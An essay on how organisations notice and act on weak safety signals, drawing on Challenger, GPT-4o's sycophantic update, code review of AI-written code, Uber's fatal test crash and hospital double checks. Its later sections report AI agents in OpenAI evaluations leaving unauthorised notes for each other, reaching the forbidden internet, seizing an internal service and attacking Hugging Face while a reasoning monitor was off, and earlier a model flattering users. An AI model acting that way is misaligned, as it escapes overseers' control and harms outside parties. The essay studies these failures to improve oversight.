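After studying NASA documents held at the US National Archives, Diane Vaughan concluded that people had followed the rules and made a terrible mistake. She had started from the familiar version of the story, in which managers worried about the schedule and knowingly overruled engineers who had been right all along. The Commission had treated NASA's repeated waivers of a launch constraint on the boosters as a way of ignoring a rule. But Vaughan (2004) explains in *Theorizing disaster* that a constraint at NASA required an extra review, and a waiver was the signed record that allowed an exception after that review.

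Vaughan traced the mistake through nearly a decade of decisions about the boosters. When engineers found O-ring damage after a flight, they first treated it as a sign of possible danger, then analysed it, decided that the joint could tolerate it, and classed it as an acceptable risk. Several undamaged flights might follow, suggesting that a fix had worked. When damage later became frequent, people came to see it as routine. Each decision to fly set a precedent for the next. Vaughan named this process normalization of deviance, and it involved engineers as well as managers. The engineers who opposed the *Challenger* launch had written the earlier assessments that accepted the damage.

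That history probably made their doubt harder to defend, because they had to explain why something they had accepted before was now a reason to stop, and they had no figures to support them. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), Vaughan describes a "trust in numbers" among engineers, who give quantitative methods more authority than intuition. NASA didn't ignore every concern, however, as the same booster engineers had previously obtained a two-month launch delay.

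The figures were missing partly because of earlier choices. Vaughan recounts in *System Effects* that the Commission found managers and engineers had not carefully analysed the flight history, so they lacked the data to judge the risk properly that night. Similarly, OpenAI had discussed sycophancy but had not built a release test for it. In both cases, the lack of a number reflected what people had chosen to study more than how large the danger was.

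### Where the comparison fails

The Thiokol engineers had much stronger grounds for their doubts than OpenAI's testers. They could name the part that might fail, explain how cold would affect it, and show photographs of the damage from an earlier flight. OpenAI's testers had an impression, and OpenAI doesn't say that any of them predicted what went wrong.

OpenAI's decision-makers knew that testers were uneasy and launched anyway, whereas the most senior NASA officials responsible for the launch never heard about the engineers' objections. But the engineers' objections had more formal power at first than the testers' unease, because they led to an official recommendation against launching, which Thiokol's managers had to reverse before the launch could go ahead.

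OpenAI could also undo its decision. It restored the old model in about a day, though this didn't help anyone who had already acted on the new model's advice. A shuttle launch was irreversible, so a much weaker doubt should have been enough to delay it.

Normalization of deviance fits NASA's case better than OpenAI's, because OpenAI describes unease about a single launch, and one launch can't show a pattern of repeatedly accepting the same warning.

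There is also far less evidence about OpenAI. Vaughan had more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and the transcripts of 160 interviews. OpenAI wrote its own short account within a week of starting the rollback. Even the Commission, with all its evidence, gave a distorted picture of the teleconference. Of the fifteen working engineers who took part, it called only the seven who had opposed the launch. OpenAI's account may be similarly lopsided. It mentions the testers who turned out to be right, but not how many others liked the update, or how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that caused no trouble.

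NASA's later history suggests checking OpenAI's promise years after the company made it. After *Challenger*, NASA opened the whole launch review to engineers and made many other changes. In 2003 it lost another shuttle, *Columbia*, after years of accepting damage from falling foam. Investigators found that later budget decisions had helped undo some of the earlier improvements. According to Hawaii Reporter, Vaughan told them that engineers' hunches still got no high-level attention without hard data. A company is likely to take its testers seriously in the months after an embarrassing failure, so checking whether it still does five years later is a harder test.

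### What a doubt is worth

A doubt can be evidence even if the person who has it can't put a number on it. Its strength as evidence depends on how much more often people have such doubts about flawed updates than about sound ones. The following figures are illustrative and do not describe OpenAI or any other company.

Suppose 5% of updates have a serious flaw. Testers object to 60% of the flawed updates and 10% of the sound ones. An A/B test gives a good result for 80% of flawed updates and 90% of sound ones, whether or not testers have objected. Out of 2,000 updates:

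| | Flawed | Sound | Chance of a serious flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| All updates | 100 | 1,900 | 5% |
| Testers object | 60 | 190 | 24% |
| Testers object and the A/B test is good | 48 | 171 | 22% |

The objection makes a serious flaw almost five times as likely, and the good A/B result barely changes that because flawed updates pass this test nearly as often as sound ones. If only 20% of flawed updates passed, a good result would lower the chance of a serious flaw from 24% to about 7%. But if the flaw itself pleases users, flawed updates might pass more often than sound ones. If 95% of them passed, a good result would raise the chance slightly, to 25%.

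More tests help only if they can detect the flaw. A hundred good scores in maths and coding are very weak evidence of whether a model flatters people. But if a second group of testers with the same success rates objected independently, the chance of a flaw would rise from 22% to 63%. It would rise much less if the two groups had talked to each other or tried the same questions.

When testers don't object, the chance of a flaw falls from 5% to 2.3%, assuming they are still looking for flaws and willing to speak. Their silence is much weaker evidence if they put their effort elsewhere because the company rewards only launches, or if they have seen colleagues punished for objecting.

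How a manager responds to a 22% chance that an update is flawed depends largely on the burden of proof. A manager who requires proof of a flaw before delaying will launch, because the update is probably sound, while one who requires proof of safety will wait, because a 78% chance of being sound is far from proof. The Thiokol managers switched from the second standard to the first in one evening.

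Comparing the harm from a delay with the harm from a flawed launch is more sensible than demanding proof either way. Suppose a delay would give the company time to find any serious flaw. At a 22% chance of such a flaw, waiting is worthwhile if a flawed launch would do more than about four and a half times as much harm as the delay. If the investigation would find only half of the flaws, the launch would have to do about nine times as much harm as the delay. A week's delay for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would probably meet both conditions, but delaying a small change that the company can reverse in minutes might meet neither.

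### When to trust an expert's intuition

The result in this example depends heavily on how well testers can tell flawed updates from sound ones. If testers objected to 30% of sound updates instead of 10%, an objection would raise the chance of a flaw from 5% to only about 10%. OpenAI's account gives no such rates for its testers.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about when intuition deserves trust. Kahneman was known for showing how it goes wrong, and Klein for studying firefighters and other experts whose intuition often works. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that people develop skilled intuition when their surroundings provide reliable cues and they have enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues. They also concluded that an expert's confidence is a poor guide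 to whether the expert is right.

Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could intuitively recognise babies with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the cues they were using, some of which had never appeared in the medical literature. After nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, the researchers used the findings to create a training programme.

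As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he knew how each would perform. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt certain after learning this.

Model testers probably have the nurses' advantages when it comes to noticing that a new model answers differently. Someone who has spent months with earlier versions can spot a change and check it immediately by asking both versions the same question. Learning whether the change will hurt anyone is much harder. OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, which gave testers few outcomes to learn from. Harms such as emotional dependence may take months to appear, and by then the testers may be working on another model. A reliable cue may also become useless with the next model.

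Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill fractionated expertise, and think that most professionals have it. This suggests trusting testers more when they say a model has changed than when they say the change is harmful. "Slightly off" was a report of a change, so it was a good reason to look further but a weaker reason to conclude that the update was unsafe.

### The case against a veto

Letting any uneasy tester stop a release would be simple, but false alarms could cause too many delays. In the example, a veto for the testers as a group would stop 250 of the 2,000 updates, including 190 sound ones. A company that makes five major updates a year would have about one unnecessary delay every two years, which it could easily bear. The insurer's team makes 20 changes a week, so the same veto would cause nearly two unnecessary delays every week.

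Giving each tester a veto would be worse. If ten testers each objected to 10% of sound updates, independently of one another, about 65% of sound updates would draw at least one objection. Mistaken objections are a realistic worry because many models feel odd. Lambert says it can be hard to work out what is wrong with them, and that testers may start to wonder whether they are talking themselves into an opinion.

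Testers can also be biased and may dislike a new tone simply because they are used to the old one. Lambert suspects that people at leading laboratories use these models in more advanced ways than the average person does, which could make them poor judges of what ordinary users need. Delaying an update also keeps its improvements from users. Lambert asks whether the withdrawn version of GPT-4o might have been the better assistant for most purposes, despite being useless for personal reflection.

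Research comparing human judgement with simple formulas is another reason for caution. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. Formulas did better in 63 and people in only eight, with no difference in the other 65. Formulas have the advantage of consistency, whereas a person may judge the same case differently the second time.

But Kahneman and Klein also list what a formula needs to work, including conditions that are unlikely to change and a complete enough set of variables. OpenAI's release tests left out sycophancy, so their set of variables was not complete enough, and frequent changes to models make it doubtful that conditions will stay the same. Testers are valuable mainly because they notice things that nobody thought to measure, which a formula built from existing measurements can't do.

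A veto could also stop testers from improving. If every objection blocks a release, they never learn which of the blocked updates would have been fine. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who seemed able to predict which patients would develop typhoid. The doctor was in fact spreading the disease by feeling patients' tongues with unwashed hands. Testers could make a less dramatic version of this mistake. If each objection led to changes and then to a smooth release, they might take the smooth release as proof that the original model had been dangerous.

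A more practical rule would be to investigate every serious doubt briefly. The interviews with the nurses are a good model for the first step. Someone would ask the tester which conversations felt wrong, then put the questions from those conversations to the old and new versions of the model. A colleague reading the GPT-4o answers might have noticed that the new version kept agreeing with the user. The team could then have written a few hundred conversations in which a user proposes a bad plan, and counted how often each version approved. This might have taken a few days, and it would have given managers a comparison to weigh against the A/B results in place of the tester's impression.

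Kahneman and Klein recommend another method, the premortem, for doubts that nobody has yet expressed. Before going ahead, a team imagines that its project has failed disastrously, and each member spends two minutes writing down why. They then read out their reasons in turn, starting with the leader. This makes it easier to voice doubts that people might suppress once the team is committed to a plan. Research suggests that people think of more criticisms when they take failure as certain. The extra criticisms may not be good, so a premortem is better for finding things to test than for deciding whether to launch.

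An investigation also needs a time limit, or a vague doubt could hold up a release indefinitely. If the team has found nothing when time runs out, the next step should depend on why. If it ran a test that would probably have exposed the problem, it has good reason to go ahead. If it had no way to measure the problem, as with the cold O-rings, the doubt is as strong as it was at the start. In that case, a company could still release a reversible update to a small group of volunteers and watch closely, but it should delay an irreversible decision until someone can test for the problem.

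## Review by colleagues that nobody requires

When the insurer's engineer doubted the chatbot's improved score, a colleague pointed out that the test conversations contained hardly any angry customers. Software companies have a formal version of this exchange called code review, in which someone other than the author reads a change before it goes into the product. Many require a reviewer to approve each change. This rule can make someone click "approve", but it can't easily make them wonder why the change is needed or ask the author about it. Wondering and asking are informal checks even where approval is compulsory.

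### What reviewers did at Microsoft

Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, compared what people at Microsoft wanted from code review with what they got. They watched 17 staff review code, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. Among both managers and programmers, 44% said their top reason for reviewing code was to find defects. But only 78 of the comments (14%) were about defects. Most of those concerned small slips in logic, while six dealt with high-level problems and five with security. Suggestions for tidier or more readable code were twice as common as comments about defects.

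These percentages may understate how many defects reviewers found. Bacchelli and Bird sampled only discussions with at least two comments, which left out any remark that the author acted on without replying. A single comment can also prevent a serious failure. Still, much of what people valued in reviews had little to do with catching errors in the change itself.

Some of the value of review came from programmers having to explain their code. One manager wrote that the discipline of explaining code to peers raised the code's standard, and thought the process mattered even more than the result. A programmer who expects a colleague to ask about a clumsy shortcut may remove it before anyone sees it. The review software then records no criticism, just as it would if the reviewer hadn't read the change.

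A second person also brings different knowledge. Of the programmers surveyed, 91% said that unfamiliar files took longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, mainly because they noticed subtler problems. Understanding the reason for a change was the hardest part of reviewing, and finding defects required more understanding than any other aim. In 20% to 40% of cases, reviewers therefore went to talk to the change's author in person, and these conversations do not appear in the review software.

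Reviews also spread knowledge through a team. One developer added a mailing list as an optional reviewer so that everyone would hear about a change before it went in. A manager used reviews to prepare "backup developers" for code that only one or two people understood. The benefit may come months later, in different work. For example, an engineer who once reviewed the insurer's release test would know which folder it reads from and could object if someone wanted to delete that folder.

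### Reviewing code that no person wrote

At Microsoft in 2012, a reviewer who didn't understand a change could ask the person who wrote it. An AI agent will also answer questions about its code, but *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) argues that the answers are less useful, because a reviewer can't question a language model about its intent as they would a colleague, and even a record of the model's reasoning may contain invented reasons. People also forget or invent their reasons, and some have left the company by the time anyone asks. But a human author usually had some purpose in mind, and may realise while explaining it that the code does something else.

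*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) uses a sample of 3,100 articles and Reddit threads to build a theory of how agent-written code affects review. According to the theory, reviewers have to reconstruct the code's purpose, and its polished appearance makes them less suspicious. If they approve it without understanding it, the team accumulates "comprehension debt", code that works but that nobody can explain, which makes later reviews harder. The theory organizes practitioners' opinions into a form that researchers can test, but Agarwal and colleagues have not tested it.

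Practitioners say they review AI-written changes more strictly than human-written ones. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners the same questions about both. About 61% said they required more evidence for AI-written changes. If they still had doubts at the end of a review, 44% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human-written one. Twice as many would pause a review of an AI-written change as of a human-written one because it was unclear who owned the change.

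People may act differently from how they answer surveys. Rahman and colleagues also summarise an experiment by Singh and colleagues, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a small revision labelled as the work of a person or an AI. The label had no clear effect, but developers accepted more faulty revisions when the code was complicated. People may overstate their caution in surveys, or one short revision may not be enough to make them cautious.

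Records from public software projects show how easily a simple count can mislead. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, compared changes written by agents and by people in the same projects. People took part visibly in reviewing 30% of the agents' changes and 31% of the human ones, so a dashboard showing human participation would report almost no difference. The details differed a lot more:

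| | Agent-written changes | Human-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| Changes with visible human participation | 30% | 31% |
| Reviewed changes that only people reviewed | 8% | 25% |
| Human comments that gave instructions to an AI tool | 26% | 2% |

Telling an agent to fix a failing test doesn't show that anyone considered whether the change was a good idea. The remaining human comments aren't all careful reviews either, because Duma and colleagues' category includes remarks such as "thanks" and "done". Some people may also have read changes closely without leaving a comment.

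Agarwal and colleagues found that over 50% of merged agent-written changes had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards the rate for human-written changes, which stayed at about 14%. However, for 40.1% of agent-written changes, the only person who examined the change was the one who had given the agent the task. The equivalent figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. Agent-written code gets more independent review than human code if that person counts as an independent reviewer, but less if they count as an author checking their own work. They are well placed to see whether the agent did what they meant, but not to notice that they asked for the wrong thing.

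The recovery seems to conflict with the habituation study, in which reviewers approved more agent-written code over time and commented on it less. Yu and colleagues also found that approval of human-written code fell in the same projects over the same period, so a general loosening of standards is unlikely to explain the rise. Both findings could be right if more changes now have a human reviewer but each reviewer looks less closely.

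AI tools also review code, and they concentrate on what managers usually ask reviewers to do. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations from 300 public projects. More than 95% of the AI reviewers' comments were about defects or improvements to the code, whereas people also discussed testing, tried to understand the change, and passed on knowledge. A good AI reviewer could well find more deep defects than Microsoft's reviewers, who found few. But a company that replaced its reviewers with AI would still need another way for staff to learn how the system works.

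Replacing peer review with AI review might also remove some of the pressure to do careful work. Alami et al. (2025), in *Engagement in Code Review*, found that engineers reviewed by peers felt a shared responsibility to their team. With an AI reviewer, they had no colleague to disappoint and felt responsible only to their own professional standards. Those standards may be enough for some people.

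### Asking Claude before a colleague

Colleagues do much of their checking when one asks another a question in the middle of a task. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that questions employees used to ask colleagues now went first to Claude, the company's AI model. One employee sent 80% to 90% of their questions to Claude.

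The same employee was asking far more questions than before, so this figure doesn't show that colleagues got fewer. If the total had risen five to ten times, colleagues would be getting about as many as before. Anthropic didn't count the questions. About half of those interviewed said collaboration in their team hadn't changed, while others reported less contact. A senior engineer was sad that junior staff came with questions less often, but thought they were getting better answers and learning faster.

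Claude also has an advantage over colleagues because it is always available. An engineer who would once have kept a doubt to themselves can now get a second opinion at midnight. In the insurer's case, an AI model with access to the test conversations might have noticed the lack of angry customers more reliably than a colleague who happened to remember it.

When a junior engineer asks a senior colleague how to delete a folder, the colleague learns that someone is about to delete it. If the engineer asks Claude instead, Claude could answer correctly without anyone else on the team finding out. Claude may also lack an important fact that people know but have never written down. One employee said that Claude had reduced their dependence on the team by 80%, but that the last 20% was crucial and they still talked to people about it. This depends on employees recognising which questions they still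 need to take to colleagues.

Some staff worried about losing the skill to supervise Claude. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision", because using Claude well requires coding skills that using Claude may erode. A security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", like the idea of a talented junior engineer. Only someone with experience would have seen the problem. Some engineers did tasks without Claude to maintain their skills. Others were less concerned, and one argued that coding would never go back to how it was.

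Anthropic's study did not measure any safety outcome, such as errors, incidents or missed problems, before and after people changed whom they asked, so we can't tell from it whether the company became more or less safe. The answers were not anonymous, and the interviewees were the first 53 people to respond. They were using the models of mid-2025, which are far weaker than today's, so more questions may have moved to Claude since. Merged code changes per engineer per day rose 67% when the company adopted Claude Code, and this favourable change is the one a dashboard would have picked up.

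### The second person in Uber's test cars

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across the road. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but was streaming a television show on a phone. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

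Until the autumn of 2017, each of Uber's test cars carried two people. One sat at the wheel, and the other sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, following the car's path and noting unusual events. Uber then installed a tablet that made the notes easier to enter, and gave both jobs to the person at the wheel. This allowed the company to run more test cars.

Uber had replaced the listed part of the passenger's job, much as the Australian government did with its compliance officers. The NTSB concluded that the company had also removed a layer of safety. A second person could spot a hazard and act on it, and their presence reminded the operator of the operator's duties. The remaining operator also had more work and had to look away from the road to enter a note. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and made watching the road an explicit part of the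 passenger's job.

The operator spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. Someone in the next seat would have had 39 minutes on public roads to notice, but would also have had to say something. Nobody can prove that a second person would have prevented the crash, since they might have been looking at the laptop.

Removing the second person probably weakened another check. Each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Uber encouraged operators to report colleagues who broke the rules, but an operator who works alone has no colleague in the car to see a violation. Nobody had reported this operator, who had received a reward for good performance in the last quarter of 2017.

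Uber had also switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking during automated driving, because the Volvo's radar could interfere with Uber's own. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations. After the crash, Uber turned the braking back on, put a second person back in the car, added a camera system that warned inattentive operators, and tested only at low speed on a one-mile loop. Its later record therefore can't show how much the second person contributed.

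### Amazon's disputed approval rule

Unlike Uber, which removed a second person, Amazon reportedly decided to add one. In early March 2026, some customers could not see prices or check out on Amazon's website and app. Amazon blamed "a software code deployment". The *Financial Times* then reported on internal documents that described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning they affected many systems or users. The documents listed AI-assisted changes among the factors.

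*Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, The Decoder's summary of that report, said that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change. It also mentioned reports that Amazon's AI coding tools might have contributed to two outages at AWS, the company's cloud business.

Amazon denied much of this. According to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026), the company told *Fortune* that only one of the incidents under discussion involved AI and that none involved AI-written code. It also said that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior approval for AI-assisted changes, and that AWS was not involved in these incidents.

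The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. An AI tool can contribute to an outage without writing any code, for instance by giving an engineer bad advice, and a manager can propose a rule that the company never adopts. But the public evidence doesn't settle what happened, so the case doesn't prove that AI-written code caused the outages or that senior approval would have prevented them.

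Requiring senior engineers to approve juniors' changes would probably bring in useful knowledge, because senior engineers tend to know which systems depend on each other. But they would also need time to use that knowledge. Suppose one senior engineer approves the work of five juniors, each of whom submits four changes a day, and a proper review takes 15 minutes. Reviewing then takes five hours a day. If AI tools double the number of changes, it takes ten, and the senior engineer will have to skim or let the changes wait.

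### Double checks in hospitals

Hospitals have studied compulsory second checks for longer than AI companies have. Many require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them to a patient. In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama and colleagues (2020) reviewed 13 studies of the practice and judged three to be good quality. Of those three, one found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no association, and one measured only how often staff followed the rule. None of the 13 studies examined whether double-checking reduced harm to patients.

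*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook and colleagues, 2021) reports on direct observation of nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. Nurses nearly always did a double check where the rules required one, but the second nurse checked independently, without first hearing the other's answer, in only 1% of cases. In more than 90%, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. Errors were not significantly less common with these checks than without them.

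This is weak support for double-checking, but it doesn't prove that the practice is useless. Nurses skipped or failed to complete so few of the required checks that the comparison was imprecise. The result was compatible with anything from a reduction of about a third in the odds of an error to an increase of about a fifth. Independent checks were too rare for the study to show whether they work.

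In the same hospital, nurses double-checked about a quarter of the doses for which the rules didn't require it, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for the doses they checked. This is encouraging for informal checks, which may help because a nurse who chooses to ask has a real question. But nurses who ask for a second opinion may also be more careful in general, which would make the check look more effective than it is. If they ask mainly about difficult doses, the comparison would instead understate the benefit.

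### Reviewers with the same blind spots

A second reviewer helps only by catching errors that the first one missed. How many they catch depends on their skill, but also on whether they tend to miss the same things. Suppose that half of the insurer's errors are mistakes in the code, and the other half come from not knowing how customers behave. In each of these pairs, either reviewer working alone would catch 70% of all errors:

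| Pair of reviewers | Share of errors the pair catches |
|---|---|
| Both catch all the coding errors and the same 40% of the customer errors | 70% |
| Both catch all the coding errors and, independently, 40% of the customer errors | 82% |
| Each independently catches 70% of both kinds | 91% |
| One catches all the coding errors and 40% of the customer errors, and the other does the reverse | 100% |

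A manager who knew only each reviewer's catch rate couldn't tell these pairs apart. In the first pair, the second reviewer doubles the work but catches nothing the first one misses. The last pair catches more than two reviewers whose misses are unrelated, because each tends to catch what the other misses.

The best second reviewer may therefore be someone who would make a poor first reviewer. Suppose half of all errors are coding errors and half are customer errors. An experienced claims handler who can't read code but catches 80% of the customer errors would catch only 40% of all errors alone. An engineer who catches every coding error and 40% of the customer errors would catch 70%. Adding the handler would raise that to 94%, while adding a second engineer just like the first would raise it to 82% at most.

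An AI agent that reviews its own code is likely to resemble the top of the table. It may catch slips, but if it misunderstood the request, it may check the code against the same misunderstanding. In a 2026 survey by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, 47% of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe said that their organisations relied on agents to review code those agents had written (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders*). CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and could benefit if companies worried about this practice.

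In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it, so the 47% doesn't mean that people have stopped reviewing the code. If everyone answered both questions, at least 29% must be in both groups. The quality of these reviews is less certain. Only 26% were very confident they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones, and 11% said they mostly checked whether the code ran and passed its tests. Such a reviewer may add very little if the agent also wrote the tests.

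Using a different AI model as the reviewer should help if its weaknesses are different, but they may not be, since developers often train models on similar material. Human reviewers can share a model's weaknesses too. In Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, people did worst on the ones the classifier missed, which is where the company needed them most. Two engineers who trained together and have always worked on the same product may share even more blind spots.

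Reviewers can also make each other less careful. Suppose one reviewer working alone would catch 80% of errors, but each of two reviewers relaxes and catches only 55%. Even if their misses are independent, together they catch 1 − 0.45², or about 80%. The company then pays for a second reviewer without catching more errors, yet a record with two approvals looks safer than a record with one.

Keeping reviewers completely apart would solve some of these problems but lose some benefits. Microsoft's reviewers needed to hear the author's reasons to find anything subtle, yet hearing those reasons first can steer a reviewer towards the author's answer, as with the nurses. A reasonable compromise is for reviewers to look first and talk afterwards. The insurer's colleague could read a few of the test conversations and write down any concerns before hearing why the engineer thinks the score improved.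 If two reviewers do this separately, comparing their lists also gives a rough estimate of how many problems both missed, using a method called capture–recapture. They can then discuss their lists with the engineer.

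## Passing on what someone has noticed

The insurer's colleague mentioned the missing angry customers because the engineer had asked. Often nobody asks, and a person who sees something odd has to decide whether to tell anyone. Suppose, after a new release of the chatbot, a call centre worker speaks to two customers who believe they have missed a deadline for claiming. A claims handler sees fewer claims for water damage than usual, and an engineer sees that the chatbot's conversations have got shorter. Any of these could easily be chance. Someone who heard about all three might ask the chatbot about water damage and discover that it was inventing a deadline.

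For that to happen, somebody has to notice an oddity, judge it worth mentioning, and reach someone with the authority to act. That person then has to connect it with the other signs. If any of these steps fails, the chatbot goes on misinforming customers, and the figures on the dashboard may even improve, because shorter conversations and fewer claims both look like savings.

### Signs that are weak alone

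Assume that 1% of the insurer's releases have a serious hidden fault, which at 50 releases a year gives the one fault every two years used earlier. Each of the three signs follows half of the faulty releases and a tenth of the sound ones, independently of the others. How worried a person should be then depends on how many signs they have heard about:

| Signs a person knows about | Chance of a serious fault |
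|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| One | 5% |
| Two | 20% |
| Three | 56% |

Each of the three employees knows about only one sign, so each is right to think there is probably nothing wrong. If they tell a manager only when they think the chance of a fault is above 10%, all three will keep quiet, and nobody will learn that the signs together make a fault more likely than not. People therefore need a much lower threshold for mentioning something than for stopping work.

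A lower threshold brings more false alarms. If staff mentioned every sign, a manager would hear about 16 a year, and about 15 of those would concern sound releases. But a manager who investigated only when two or more signs concerned the same release would do so once or twice a year and find half of the faulty releases. The insurer could easily handle that many investigations. A laboratory that runs thousands of tests would have to sort the mentions before anyone could compare them, and would lose some in the sorting.

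### What people at OpenAI knew, and when

Staff at OpenAI had seen parts of the Hugging Face problem weeks before the attack. The agents were already leaving notes for each other on their unauthorised message board, and some had reached the internet when they weren't allowed to. The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August 2026 gives the dates:

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw or learned | What followed |
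|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the notes, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to an evaluation in which agents were using the notes | On-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5 July | After an internal service failed, responders found that agents had gained control of it | Staff repaired the service, and evaluations resumed on 7 July |
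| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | Another alert showed unusual activity inside OpenAI | Responders began stopping the evaluations |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had left | The two companies compared findings and made the connection |

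The agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, about six weeks after the sighting in May and two weeks after the advice in June.

On 5 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the notes or understand what the contact between agents meant. They therefore treated the incident as a compromised service, and the agents were back on the internet about a day after the repair. Someone who also knew what the team had seen in May could have recognised a second breakout by agents that shared what they learned. That might have justified keeping the evaluations stopped for longer. It might also have changed nothing, since the on-call staff in June knew about the notes and still let the evaluation continue.

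The exchange with Hugging Face on 17 July was another chance to pass on what someone had noticed. OpenAI's staff asked whether the attack had affected OpenAI, and apparently had no reason yet to ask whether OpenAI had caused it. Someone who remembered the forbidden internet access might have had a reason to. Each company had evidence that was much more informative when combined with the other's. On 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that one of OpenAI's systems appeared in Hugging Face's investigation, and that it had already replaced two of the login details OpenAI had found.

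### Signs missed and signs left unconnected

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* summed up the report by saying that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". Missing a sign and failing to act on one are different problems that need different remedies.

Some events went unnoticed when they happened. Agents left their first notes to each other about two weeks before OpenAI's team saw any. They gained control of the internal service on 26 June, but responders didn't discover this until 5 July. OpenAI's account doesn't show that anyone there noticed the attack on Hugging Face while it was under way. A more open culture would not have helped here, because people can't pass on what they haven't seen. Better monitoring might have helped. OpenAI had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running it on these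 evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

More monitoring would have helped less with the signs that people did see. On 27 June, the monitoring worked, and the responders traced the alert to its source but judged that the evaluation could go on. OpenAI gives no reason for this judgement. A plausible reason is that the agents were taking a test of hacking skills, so an alert about apparent hacking would not have seemed strange.

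OpenAI's two accounts also describe the early signals differently. Both say "with the benefit of hindsight", but the technical report says that some signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the announcement says they "should have". The announcement's wording implies that people fell short of what the company ought to expect, whereas "could" means only that the information was available. Neither document explains what standard the on-call staff were supposed to apply.

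No outsider has published an examination of those decisions. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, investigated how the agents behaved and what they were reasoning about. They looked at 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as in scope (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The sighting in May, the advice in June and the discovery on 5 July came earlier.

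At least one related warning did reach people with authority. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees e-mailed top executives about security months before the attack. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems. If the newspaper's account is right, the two employees noticed a weakness, judged it important and told the right people, but the executives put the schedule first.

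### Structural secrecy

Nothing published so far suggests that anyone at OpenAI deliberately hid the sighting in May. Information can also be lost through structural secrecy, one of the four mechanisms that Barkett and colleagues list, which doesn't require anyone to hide anything. Vaughan developed the idea in her study of *Challenger*. When work is divided among specialists, each group sees only part of a problem and describes it in terms that other groups may not follow. Managers can't read everything their staff write, so each level shortens what it passes up. The people at each level may choose sensibly what to leave out, but if three levels in turn each pass on one concern in five, only one in 125 reaches the top.

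At NASA, damage to the booster seals had come to seem routine. Vaughan found that other signals were weak, meaning nobody could tell at the time what they implied. The May sighting at OpenAI may have been both weak and routine. AI developers often catch models looking for shortcuts in tests, so a note left by one agent is easy to take for another shortcut.

OpenAI's explanation is close to the idea of structural secrecy. OpenAI says that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it may take people from several specialist teams. A security engineer who finds a compromised service will naturally ask how the intruder got in and how to keep it out. A researcher who studies whether models follow human intentions might care more that separate agents had found each other. The July response dealt with the security engineer's questions.

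OpenAI reorganised its safety teams only at the end of July, so the reorganisation can't explain these failures. The company is now writing rules on which kinds of behaviour staff must report upwards, whether a monitor or an employee notices them, and on who may stop an evaluation or approve restarting it. The rules cover unauthorised contact between agents, so they would have settled the question that on-call staff faced in June. They will help less with unusual behaviour that isn't on the list, because someone would still have to decide that it was worth mentioning.

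A required pause before restarting work could help to connect such signs. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The evaluations that resumed on 7 July were not training runs, but a similar requirement would have obliged someone to write down why it was safe to go on. Doing that properly would have meant asking other teams what they had seen.

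### *Columbia* and the wrong channel

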